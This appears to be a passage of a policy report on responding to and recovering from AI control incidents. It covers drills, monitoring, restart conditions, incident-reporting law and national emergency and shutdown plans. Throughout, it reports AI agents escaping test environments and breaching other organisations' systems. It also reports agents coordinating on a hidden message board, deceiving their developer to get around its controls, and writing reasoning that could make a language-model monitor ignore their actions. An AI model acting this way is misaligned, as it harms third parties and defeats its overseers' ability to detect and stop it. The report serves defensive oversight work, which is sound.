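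| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then voluntarily share more |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

Under the first practice, developers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their controls. The agencies want both people and AI systems to test those controls, but would use AI only where a stray agent could not harm critical systems. OpenAI's tests before its October restart came close to this limit because some of the testing agents escaped onto the live internet. Whether the tests would have been within the limit depends on what those agents could have reached.

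### Drills and staff readiness

The agencies ask for drills that cover recovery and reporting as well as detection and response. They also want developers to decide beforehand what counts as an incident or a near-miss and how to score its severity. They list severity scores as an area for future work and offer no common scale yet. Until they do, a developer can make an incident look minor by how it defines its own scale.

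Practice 1 also asks for a written policy that matches responses to defined scenarios, with software to enforce them automatically. Staff can then rehearse the policy itself. But one successful drill proves little about a stop mechanism. If the mechanism fails one time in ten, it will pass a single drill 90% of the time. For a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure, a developer needs 22 drills:

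1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90.

Twenty-two full exercises would be a lot, but a developer can stop internal evaluations 22 times in a month with little disruption. The tests should include different kinds of workload, since a stopping mechanism may work perfectly on one kind and never on another.

### Checking the monitors

Developers should make sure agents can't access the monitoring software or its logs, and should treat anything an agent writes as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. If the monitor runs on a language model, a sentence in the agent's written reasoning might cause it to ignore the agent's next action.

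Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the agencies recommend using several monitoring models that can check one another, ideally from different model families. For investigations, according to a summary in the National Law Review, they similarly recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from outside the family under investigation cross-check the analysis. METR and Redwood's review of the July incident fell short of this because it relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face came closer by using GLM-5.2, although it chose that model for other reasons.

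The agencies also suggest placing *canaries*, decoys that an agent should encounter only if it has left its permitted area. If an agent touches a canary and the main monitor has raised no alert, the developer knows the monitor has missed something and doesn't have to wait for a victim to report it.

### Shutting agents down

When an agent misbehaves, the developer should stop it automatically and pause similar agents according to the severity of the incident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover monitor outages and tampering. Under such a policy, losing a monitor is a reason to stop the agents even if they have done nothing wrong. The developer therefore needs reliable monitors, or people will start to override the rule after a few false stops.

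"Similar" is hard to interpret here. On 20 July, OpenAI could have taken it to mean agents on the same task, model or network. It eventually stopped all three groups, but that took five days. A developer can avoid that delay by listing the agents in each group in advance and preparing the command that stops each group.

After stopping the agents, developers should revoke any credentials the agents reached and search for anything they left behind, such as hidden communication channels and *backdoors* (concealed ways back in). Developers should also preserve the weights, saved versions of the model and records of the agents' actions. These records should include actions that the controls blocked, which can seem harmless but show what the agents were trying to do.

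### What has to be true before a restart

The agencies say an organisation should start or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only when its senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk after a structured assessment. One assessment can cover several runs.

Practice 7 sets out the evidence they should have:

- Staff have rebuilt the affected systems from verified copies of the weights, the software and its settings.
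- They have patched or reported the flaws that the agents exploited.
- They have confirmed that the monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown mechanisms all work.
- They have shown that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

Someone must then document the decision and the risk that remains, and the organisation should write an after-action report.

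This list is much better than a requirement to fix the cause, because most of it concerns oversight rather than the service. It would stop a developer from treating the incident as over once a server is running again. But two of the items can give false reassurance.

Rebuilding from a verified copy removes anything an intruder or an agent has added. But if the model misbehaved without anyone tampering with it, the verified copy has the same tendencies as the one the developer shut down. So after a control incident, the developer also has to put tighter limits on the model, train it further or replace it with another model.

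A replay tests whether a monitor recognises a recorded sequence of actions. New agents may do something else, so a developer also needs to run some. Suppose 4% of agents would look for a way to contact others, which is roughly the share that used the July message board if OpenAI launched 30,000. To have a 95% chance of including at least one such agent, a test needs 74:

1 − 0.96^74 ≈ 0.95.

They also have to run together, because an agent running alone would find nobody to contact.

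For incidents during training, the agencies ask for "training-safe recovery", meaning a repair that neither reinforces the behaviour that caused the incident nor makes future misbehaviour harder to detect. Anthropic modified its detection software with this risk in mind, and OpenAI avoided it in September by abandoning the model.

### The early restart under these practices

OpenAI had met some of these conditions when it resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. It had rebuilt the package service, closed the security hole it knew about and told the vendor. Meeting two other conditions would probably have changed the outcome.

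The agencies' more important recommendation is that developers monitor agents' reasoning and confirm before a restart that the monitors work. The ExploitGym evaluations had no such monitor, so a developer following this recommendation would have had to add one or delay the restart.

The replay would have helped only if the responders had replayed enough. Their leaders didn't know about the message board that colleagues had already seen, so they wouldn't have thought to include it. A restart file should therefore contain every earlier alert about the same agents or service, even those that staff dismissed.

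The requirement that leaders be satisfied might have changed nothing, because whoever approved the restart was presumably satisfied. OpenAI hasn't said who that was. A single assessment could also have covered every batch of agents that OpenAI launched from 8 to 11 July. An assessment would be more useful if it stated how many agents it covered and expired when the developer exceeded that number or an alert contradicted one of its assumptions.

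The practices would have helped more with the September incident, because checking the shutdown mechanism before restarting the large run might well have revealed the fault in the automatic stop. Their effect on the 27 June alert is less clear. Automatic shutdown would have taken the decision away from the on-call staff, but only if scanning the internal network during a hacking test had counted as serious under OpenAI's own severity criteria.

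A developer that follows all ten practices still decides which actions are significant, which agents are similar and how much remaining risk to accept. Outside auditors may assess its procedures, but it doesn't need their approval to restart. By contrast, the FAA decided when the 737 MAX could fly again.

### NIST's plan for its main guide

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings as Internal Report 8621. Participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may move faster than people can respond. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they were also concerned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many connected services. They suggested containing an agent by withdrawing its permissions, which takes effect wherever the agent is running, as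 long as every service checks those permissions.

They also noted that AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. This is another reason to preserve the original records instead of relying on a rerun.

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, the main US guide to responding to computer security incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a Part B, which NIST is still considering, on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Control incidents would fit in Part B. Without it, security teams will find advice on protecting AI systems in the main guide, but may need another source on how to stop them. NIST also plans a community of organisations that would hold tabletop exercises and exchange lessons, as well as work on logging.

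### Two other frameworks

Japan's approach starts with the organisations that use AI in their business. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, proposes an AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS) based on *observability*, or how well people can see what an AI system is doing and why, and *controllability*, or how precisely they can limit the effects.

| | People can control it | People can't control it |
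|---|---|---|
| **People can observe it** | The ideal, with fast containment and recovery | They see the problem but can't intervene |
| **People can't observe it** | They can act but don't know the cause, so they may do too much | Nobody is managing the system |

The institute worries that organisations without enough observability will shut down far more than they need to. OpenAI's responders in early July were in the bottom-left position of the matrix, because they could switch off the service but couldn't see what the agents were writing. They made the opposite mistake and resumed too much. The matrix correctly identifies the ability they lacked, but how people act without it depends on their incentives. A hospital or a bank may stop everything because it fears harming its customers, while a developer in the middle of an evaluation may prefer to carry on.

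Developers can usually pause a training run without interrupting anyone's service, so the Japanese concern about excessive shutdowns is more relevant to companies that use AI. The document also explores letting an AI system judge how far an incident has spread and how to limit it. That would help when events move too fast for people, provided the judging system runs on a different model from the agents. The AI Safety Institute says it isn't offering a list of best practices, and its approach book is more useful for finding gaps than for deciding on a restart.

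The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, released its AI Incident Response Framework in 2025. It adapts the usual stages of incident response to AI and provides playbooks for particular attacks, such as prompt injection and the poisoning of an AI system's stored data. The playbooks are more specific than either government's guidance, and a responder could follow one during an emergency. But they mostly treat the AI system as the target of an attack. Restoring clean data, for example, works well against poisoning but much less well when the agent itself caused the incident.

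### Organisations on the receiving end

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the US agencies neglected organisations like Hugging Face, which were not training or testing agents when somebody else's agents reached them. His company would profit from selling security to such organisations, but his examples are serious. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government system there, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies.

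Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. A victim notified after 84 days has six days to save the evidence, and one notified after four months will find that the relevant logs were deleted about a month earlier. The agencies ask developers to notify affected parties and to set up a channel for their reports, but this is voluntary, so victims can't rely on it. Organisations can keep their own logs for longer and require prompt notice in their contracts with AI suppliers. A contract doesn't help if the agents belong to a company the victim has no dealings with, as was the case for some of these victims.

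The co-founder also points out that the agencies ask a developer to revoke only the credentials it controls. The victim has to replace the rest, as Hugging Face did before it knew whose agents had taken them.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places the broadest legal duty on developers. It requires providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A final report is due within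 60 days of the incident's resolution.

Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories also commit to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Of these rules, this commitment is the closest to a restart condition, because it covers development as well as release. However, each signatory sets and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk.

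These duties may not have covered most of the July agents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and about 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. However, the European Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The July intrusion might still qualify because the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but deception counts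 only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the intrusion met those conditions, even though the agents broke into another company.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version, which closely follows California's law, dropped this. According to The Vanguard USA, a US Senate bill would also set a 72-hour deadline, but only for security incidents at large AI suppliers to the Pentagon.

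| Rule | First report | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | None in the incident duty |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days | The company judges the risk acceptable |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | None, unless the company's own framework has one |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | As in California |
| US key practices | Voluntary, beyond existing legal duties | The company's leaders are satisfied after testing the controls |

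All of these deadlines start when the company discovers or confirms an incident. OpenAI did not identify its own agents until 20 July, so a 72-hour deadline would have expired around 23 July, about ten days after the break-in ended. If companies have a duty to report incidents but no duty to monitor for them, those that monitor most closely face the earliest deadlines.

None of these laws requires a regulator's approval before a developer resumes work after an incident. Powers to order a halt are a separate matter. California offers an indirect way to enforce restart conditions. Large developers there must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they respond to critical safety incidents. If a developer included restart conditions in its framework, it would face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking them. However, developers can limit their exposure to penalties by promising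 less. The state could address this by specifying conditions that every framework must contain, starting with the tests in practice 7.

Courts may also give the voluntary practices some legal force. A lawyer who contributes to a NIST task force writes in the National Law Review that the practices can be expected to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. That seems likely for incidents after October 2026, although the agencies say they are not giving legal guidance. A court would have less reason to apply the practices to a decision made in July.

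She also advises companies to consider having lawyers direct their investigations and after-action reports, so that the companies can keep these confidential in court. This is ordinary legal caution, but it could hide the document that explains why a company restarted. A developer can reduce this conflict by recording the restart decision in a separate, normal business document with the approver's name, the test results and the remaining risk, and giving its auditors a copy.

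## National emergency plans for AI

None of the laws that require AI developers to report incidents settles what a government should do when an incident is too large for one company to handle. A developer can halt its own agents, but it can't close another company's data centre, keep a hospital running without its software or get a foreign government to act.

China has added AI to its national emergency plan, and Australia has promised to handle AI incidents under its general crisis arrangements. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, says the United States has no federal plan for responding when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Most detailed plans for managing an AI emergency are still proposals from researchers, legislators and one AI developer.

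### China's plan

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security as an area needing "mass monitoring and prevention". This puts AI into a system known as "One Plan, Three Systems", which China has built since the early 2000s and used for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that it defines who is responsible for what and lets the state move resources quickly. The Emergency Response Law, a central part of the system, divides the work into four phases:

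1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

In September 2025 TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They are advice for companies that provide AI services, and they don't cover how ministries should manage a national emergency.

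*China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. This slightly overstates what China has, which is a general emergency plan that names AI and separate guidance for companies. Naming AI is still useful because officials won't have to argue about whether the emergency system applies.

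The general system also determines who may declare an emergency. Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the national legislature can declare a state of emergency across the country or a whole province, and the central government can declare one in part of a province. For lesser emergencies, the government leading the response ends its special measures once it has the danger under control. This works for a flood, where officials can see the water go down, but they may not be able to tell whether an AI system has stopped acting.

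In early 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned companies and government agencies, and the national computer emergency team warned that it might delete emails and other important data. The episode gave regulators some practice at restricting a product, but it is weak evidence of how they would handle an agent that was already causing widespread damage.

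### The four phases for AI developers

In a paper first released in November 2025, Zhang and colleagues want China to require a *frontier safety policy* from each developer of the most advanced models. The policy lists the dangerous abilities the developer will test for and the precautions it will take if a model reaches a given level. Most of the proposal concerns prevention and early warning, and they compare their aim to writing fire-resistant building codes instead of designing fire escapes.

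For the response phase, they suggest suspending access to dangerous models, having cloud companies cut off the hardware that a runaway system needs, and calling in outside experts whom someone has vetted beforehand. For recovery and reconstruction, they propose three things:

- *blameless post-mortems*, which look for failures without punishing the people involved
- changes to safety policies based on what investigators learn
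- regular exercises that replay past incidents and near-misses

These are good ways to learn from an emergency, but they don't specify who decides whether a suspended model may return, how to check that its monitors work, or which users get computing power back first. Zhang and colleagues accept that response and recovery need further measures. A ministry could start by adding restart conditions to the fourth phase, such as the tests of monitors and shutdown tools that US agencies recommended to developers in October 2026.

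### Deciding that an emergency has begun

A government also needs a rule for when to activate its plan. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The study defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

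The RAND researchers found other gaps that make such a threshold hard to set. Experts don't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Developers do most of the testing and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Anyone can also modify an open-weight model and run it without monitoring.

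Whether the July 2026 intrusion counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. One official could say it does because OpenAI didn't know the agents were its own, while another could say it doesn't because the consequences were never potentially catastrophic. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and criteria for detection. They also want developers to rehearse escalating warnings, and governments to track computing resources and consider compulsory reporting. Their recommendations cover detection, escalation and containment, with no separate heading for recovery.

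*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US federal government would detect and respond to three hypothetical threats: a system that escapes control, the theft of a model's weights, and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons. In the first scenario, worried employees at the developer don't know whom in government to contact. The paper therefore recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. It also recommends a dedicated emergency unit, regular drills and a clearer division of duties between agencies.

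*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, become the lead agency for AI risks. It found that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left questions about legal authority unresolved. Giving CAISI the lead would settle whom to call, but it wouldn't by itself give anyone the power to stop a model.

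### Matching the shutdown to the danger

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers only disasters in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It proposes three classes of containment.

| Class | What responders restrict | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Often the developer alone |
| 1 | Computing clusters, networks or robots on a larger scale | Authorities above the developer |
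| 2 | Critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including electricity | The highest political level |

The method also depends on the cause. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too quickly for people to intervene, but none is deliberately resisting control. Gruetzemacher recommends *circuit breakers* for these cases. These are automatic stops that staff can quickly reset, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, he recommends restrictions that officials authorise one step at a time and keep in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

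Responders may not know which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection or verification. He also admits that the boundaries between the classes are unclear and that he hasn't worked out the international side. So the framework is more useful for preparing options than for choosing among them during an emergency.

His rough rule for choosing is that the damage from an incident should be about as large as the damage the containment would cause. The probability matters too. Suppose a Class 2 shutdown would kill 2,000 people and would prevent 20,000 deaths if the emergency is real. It saves lives on average if the chance that the emergency is real is above

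2,000 ÷ 20,000 = 10%.

If hospitals had enough fuel and medicine to reduce the deaths from the shutdown to 500, the bar would fall to 2.5%. This is Gruetzemacher's best argument for investing in food, medical supplies and spare power beforehand, because they save lives during a shutdown and let leaders order one sooner. But the calculation assumes the shutdown works. If it has only an even chance of working, both percentages double.

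### What to restore first

Gruetzemacher distinguishes between containing a system and neutralising it. A contained system can do no further harm for the moment, but it may start again when the networks return, so responders should neutralise it before relaxing the restrictions. Computers would then restart in a limited "safe mode" while staff check them. This plan would apply the caution that OpenAI lacked on 7 July to a whole country.

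Gruetzemacher writes that if a country has prepared well, recovery can concentrate on government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains. These priorities are sensible, but they don't give the order in which to restore services. Banks need networks, and networks need electricity, which isn't on the list. A planner would have to work out the order from what each service depends on, as Spain's grid operator did. Responders who have cut the power could follow Gruetzemacher's suggestion to disconnect the networks before turning it back on. Hospitals and water pumps would then have electricity while the AI system stayed isolated.

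He adds that a recovery would be inadequate if it restored infrastructure but concentrated power or closed off later choices. He doesn't say how to prevent this, but it could easily happen by accident. Suppose one AI company passes the restart checks a month before its competitors. Ministries, banks and hospitals all move to its models, and a year later they can't easily leave. The government would then depend on a company that it may need to shut down. The government could limit this risk by giving emergency contracts an end date and keeping enough manual controls to run essential services without AI.

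### Australia's plan and agreements drafted in advance

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 places AI incidents under the country's existing crisis framework, which assigns each type of hazard a lead minister and a coordinating agency but has no category for AI. The Strategist warns that officials could fall back on the arrangements for cyber incidents, which cover breaches of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems. An AI system that coaches someone in making a biological weapon breaches none of these, and the cyber plan would bring in the wrong people.

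The Strategist recommends that Australia have a separate AI crisis plan that states who can authorise measures such as restricting access to a model or isolating the systems it affects. The government's existing coordination body would then bring in AI companies, safety experts and data centre operators. Its staff should meet them before any emergency. Australia would also need contacts in other countries, where many of the models and companies are based.

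Many AI emergencies will look like ordinary cyberattacks at first. The breach of an Australian government system by OpenAI's agents would have fitted the existing cyber category. So the cyber team should be able to start work at once, without waiting for anyone to decide which plan applies, and bring in the AI specialists when it learns more.

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, makes a similar case for international agreements. It argues that governments in a crisis usually adapt what already exists, so they should draft treaties and protocols beforehand and decide later whether to activate them. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. The United States had a draft ready years before other countries were willing to agree.

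The example supports drafting early, but the amendment entered into force in 2019, more than two years after countries adopted it, and an AI emergency might last days. In the first hours, shorter documents would be more useful, such as an agreement to preserve logs for one another or a list of people who can answer a request to stop a model. Chatham House also notes that international bodies can prepare protocols within their existing powers, without waiting for a treaty.

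### Who could order a halt

In the United States, several proposals from the second half of 2026 would give someone this power. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft bill, and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes California's recommendations.

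| Proposal | Status in late November 2026 | Who could order a halt | Check on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | The Department of Homeland Security | It must first consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The judge decides beforehand |
| California's recommendations | Would need legislation | State officials | Developers can challenge the order in court afterwards |

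Three members of Congress have also outlined a SAFE AI Act that would include "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". The bill was still forthcoming when the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill probably wouldn't have covered that intrusion, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. It also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, this could exempt a new model for its first year on sale.

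Anthropic's draft has the clearest trigger. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that summaries of the California and SAFE AI proposals don't specify what evidence would justify a halt. Anthropic would be subject to the law it proposes and has an interest in a high threshold, but its draft would let companies know the threshold in advance.

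Asking a judge first protects developers from officials with political motives, but AI agents could keep acting for hours while the judge decides. California's approach is better for a fast-moving emergency if the court hears the developer within days. Its recommendations also require officials to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.

### If the people in charge can't be reached

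The Anthropic draft would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. An order of succession can replace an absent official, but if an attack disabled the whole department, no other agency could lawfully take over. Congress could solve this by naming a second agency that may act when Commerce doesn't respond within a set time.

Gruetzemacher goes further and suggests that the people who control infrastructure may need a default instruction to shut it down if they can't reach anyone. This would let the response continue if an AI system had cut communications, but a power failure or a storm could also cut them and trigger an unnecessary shutdown.

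An automatic national shutdown has the same weakness. Suppose a real emergency happens once a century, and the trigger gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over a century, it would wrongly shut the country down about

36,500 × 0.001 ≈ 37 times.

Even with one false alarm in 100,000 days, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a century is about 31%. For this reason, Gruetzemacher accepts that circuit breakers generally don't suit Class 2, though he would consider them with extreme thresholds. A passive trigger is much safer for steps that staff can easily reverse, such as pausing training runs. Cutting a country's electricity should require an order from a person with the authority to give it.

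### Replacement experts and computers

CNAS warns that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. In an emergency, those companies' engineers will be busy with their own systems, and one of the companies may have caused the emergency. Chatham House proposes that allied countries form rapid-response teams with staff from government AI testing institutes, which already work together.

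Sharing experts among allied countries is probably the quickest way to assemble a team, but the countries would all depend on the same small group of people. An emergency that crosses borders could lead every government to recall its experts at once, just as a citywide disaster can fill a shared recovery centre. Each country should therefore keep a minimum team of its own and treat allied help as extra.

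Responders need computing power to analyse logs and test repairs, but the proposals mostly treat it as something to cut off. A broad shutdown could close the data centres responders rely on. Chatham House suggests shared facilities for forensic work and monitoring, which would help smaller countries. A reserve of computing power need not be very expensive, since ten investigations the size of METR's would use about $4 million of computing credit. The reserve would have to be outside the networks that officials might disconnect, with an open-weight model already installed.

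### Limits on emergency powers

The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* argues that fear of AI could lead officials to claim special powers before there is any emergency. Many US states define a disaster broadly enough to include almost any man-made threat to life or property. Once a governor declares one, state law may let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement or take private property. Several states limited such powers only after governors had used them during the COVID-19 pandemic. Pennsylvania voters, for example, capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

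The Cato Institute, which generally favours limited government, proposes objective triggers for declaring an emergency, possibly including a finding by technical experts independent of the company involved. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence, and the law would list which powers apply to AI. Chatham House also wants limits on any special powers, through courts and transparency rules, but would have the powers start automatically when preset conditions are met.

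These limits wouldn't slow the first hours of a response, so they would do little harm in a real emergency. But they could conflict with Gruetzemacher's rule that restrictions stay until someone has verified that the threat is gone. If the legislature didn't vote by day 14, every halted model could lawfully restart at once instead of in stages. The law should therefore separate the end of the general emergency from permission to restart a particular model. The governor's wider powers could expire on schedule, while a court kept a specific halt in force until the developer met the conditions for restarting. The FAA similarly kept the 737 MAX grounded until the order requiring repairs took effect.

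### Protecting hospitals and defences

A shutdown can also harm people who have nothing to do with the emergency. Gruetzemacher expects that Class 2 measures could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Even a much smaller government order, such as one to halt every copy of a widely used model, may disable a hospital's scheduling system and the security software that defends a power company. A hostile state could also fake the signs of an AI emergency to trick an opponent into switching off its own defences.

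The Strategist recommends that officials understand these effects before they need to act. They could ask hospitals, utilities and the armed forces to register which models they depend on and how long they can manage without them. An order could then stop a model's training and public service immediately, but give a registered hospital six hours to switch to its fallback, under close monitoring. Such exemptions are risky when the model is trying to spread, because it could use any exempt copy. In that case the hospital's fallback has to work at once, so officials should check it before accepting the registration.

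### Testing the plans

CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024 and used them to write a guide to sharing information, which it published in January 2025. This work concerned cybersecurity, not a shutdown order. CNAS later called for regular exercises involving government, companies and non-profits, and The Strategist has called for Australia's national exercise programme to include an AI incident that spreads across several sectors.

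AI companies run private exercises too. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on their preparations for a major incident. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of her report, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, the scenarios include a rogue AI that disrupts banks, telecommunications, power or water, and the companies are also planning how to educate Congress afterwards. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises, but the Tom's Hardware article gives no results, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone practised stopping a model or restoring a service.

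A government could begin with a much smaller test. At three in the morning, without warning, it could call the official who would order a halt, then measure how long it takes to reach an engineer who can carry out the order at each major developer. It could then repeat the test with that official unavailable.
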